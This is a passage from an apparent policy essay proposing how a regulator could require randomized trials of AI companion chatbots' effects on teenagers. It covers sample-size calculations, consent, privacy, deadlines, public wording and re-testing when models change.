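In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, experts wanted the system to alert someone only in a crisis and to provide better links to professional help, while parents also wanted notifications about subjects such as sex, drugs and bullying. The experts' narrower rule seems better for an interim period, because a teenager who expects a parent to hear about every sensitive conversation may stop asking for help. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports that a bill in Congress has proposed a complete ban for minors. A ban would prevent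 any harm from the product but also end the chance to learn whether it helps.

### The size of the studies

Both studies would recruit teenagers who already use the chatbot. The researchers would randomly give half of them the ordinary version, with the interim limits in place. The other half would get a reduced version that answers questions but does not express affection, remember personal details or start conversations. Independent researchers would analyse the results after six months.

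One study would measure average well-being, loneliness and time spent with friends. The researchers would need about 6,300 teenagers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a very small difference of 0.05 standard deviations. A company with two million young users could probably recruit that many.

The second study would look for an increase in rare crises, and it would have to be much larger. Suppose that 0.15 percent of teenagers with the reduced version showed signs of suicidal planning during the measurement period, compared with 0.20 percent of those with the ordinary version. These rates are illustrative. The lower one matches OpenAI's estimate for all ChatGPT users in a week, and nobody has shown that companion features cause such an increase. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

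n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With the rates above:

n = 7.85 × (0.001498 + 0.001996) ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 110,000

The study would need about 220,000 teenagers in total, or 11 percent of the chatbot's young users. The researchers would expect about 165 cases in one group and 220 in the other. The groups have to be this large because the result depends on the difference of 55 cases, and chance alone can easily move each count by a dozen or more.

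Teenagers who missed the companion features could switch to another company's chatbot, which would make the study even harder. If half the reduced group switched and faced the same risk there, the difference between the groups would shrink by half. The researchers would then need about 470,000 people in each group, nearly half of all the product's young users. Several companies might have to share one trial, with a rule for dividing the cost like the one for pesticides.

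Researchers could run a smaller study by measuring a more common outcome. If they counted any serious worsening of depression over six months, the rates in the two groups might be 1.5 and 2.0 percent, and detecting that difference would take about 10,800 people per group. The regulator could start with this study and order the larger one only if the results were worrying. However, a chatbot could make suicide more likely among a few users without worsening depression in many others, so a reassuring result would not rule out that risk.

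The researchers could not rely on the chatbot's own records to count crises. Teenagers with the reduced version would probably talk to it less, so it would detect fewer signs of distress even if they were just as unhappy as the other group. The researchers would need to give both groups the same questionnaires and get permission from some participants to consult their medical records.

### Consent and the risks of the trial

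For a study of suicide risk, researchers would have to ask both the teenager and a parent for consent, explain the two versions and let either withdraw at any time. Agreeing to an app's terms of service is not meaningful consent to such a study. The company could not require users to participate to keep the service, or offer rewards so large that a lonely teenager would find them hard to refuse.

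Requiring parental consent would exclude some teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their families. They may include the users most at risk, so a study without them could underestimate the harm. Letting older teenagers consent for themselves would bring some of them in, but it would remove a protection from people who may be unwell. An independent ethics committee should decide whether to allow this before recruitment starts, and the researchers should report who was missing when they publish the results.

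It would be wrong to recruit teenagers who had never used a companion chatbot and give them one to see whether it hurt them. Recruiting existing users avoids this, since nobody would get more exposure than before. The reduced version could also harm someone who depends on the chatbot every evening, so the researchers should phase out the features over a few weeks and check on participants who struggle.

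The researchers would also have to help anyone who reported suicidal plans, whichever version that person was using. That help would probably prevent some deaths the study might otherwise have counted, which is one reason to measure signs of planning instead of deaths. A separate safety board should see the results as they come in and be able to stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse.

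Privacy deserves as much care as the treatment. Conversations about self-harm are among the most sensitive records a company can hold, and linking them to medical files would make a leak more damaging. For most of the analysis, researchers would need only questionnaire answers, dates and amounts of use. The transcripts could stay with the company unless a participant specifically agreed to share them.

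These requirements would slow the study down, but a trial designed to find out whether one version makes children suicidal needs stricter rules than an ordinary product test, which measures which version people use more. Companies might complain that they already test new features on users without any of these requirements.

### Deadlines, defaults and public wording

The company would have 90 days to submit a study plan and 18 months to report results. If it missed either date without a good reason, it would have to switch off the companion features for users under 18 until it complied, so it would lose users for as long as it delayed. Teenagers could still ask the chatbot for help with homework. At a hearing, the company could dispute whether it had missed a deadline, but the regulator would not have to prove harm.

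According to Carpenter and Ezell, drug companies have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the FDA because they will need its approval for their next product. A regulator could also put similar pressure on AI companies, which release new models often, by refusing to let a company add companion features for minors to its next model while an earlier study is overdue.

The company might argue that switching off features restricts speech. Out of Control makes a similar objection to approval before release, comparing it to unconstitutional censorship in advance. A default limited to minors and to features the company has failed to study would be easier to defend, but American courts could still reject it.

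The public statement should help parents make a choice, which the FDA's advice on sunscreen did not do. It could do this without calling the product dangerous: "We do not know whether this chatbot harms teenagers who use it heavily. The company must report the results of a study by June 2028. If you would rather not wait, you can turn off the companion features and keep the rest." A crisis line number should appear beside the statement.

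The regulator should decide what each result would mean before the study begins. For the larger study, it might use the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in crises:

- If the interval excludes an increase of 0.05 percentage points or more, the review ends and routine monitoring continues.
- If the whole interval is above zero, the companion features stay off for minors until the company makes them safer and tests them again.
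- If neither is true, the company gets one extension for a larger or longer study, after which the regulator has to decide on the evidence available.

Even a finding of no increase would leave some uncertainty. If both groups had a rate of 0.15 percent, the interval for the difference between them would extend about 0.03 percentage points on either side of zero. Among two million teenagers, the study could therefore miss as many as 600 additional cases. The regulator should publish that figure with its conclusion, because many parents would otherwise take "no increase found" to mean no risk.

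### When the company replaces the model

The company would probably release a new model before the 18 months ended. If each release restarted the review, the company could keep postponing the deadline by updating its product. The category, the interim limits and the deadline should therefore apply to the companion service, whichever model it runs on.

The new model would still need a check, like the benchmark test the FDA has considered for new sunscreen lotions. An AI company could run its old and new models through the same simulated conversations with teenagers in crisis, then compare them in a four-week trial that measured attachment and time spent using each model. If the new model did worse by no more than a margin set in advance, the earlier evidence would carry over. If it exceeded that margin, the company would have to repeat the longer study or keep using the old model for minors.

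This check would also give the regulator a working definition of a "material" change, based on how the chatbot behaves instead of how many lines of code the company has altered. But the check would need a standard set of test conversations. According to *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), no reproducible method yet compares the safety of different companion services under identical conditions. The regulator would have to keep some conversations secret so that a company couldn't train its model to pass them. It would also have to update the set as teenagers found new ways to use the product, while keeping enough old conversations to compare each model with the last.
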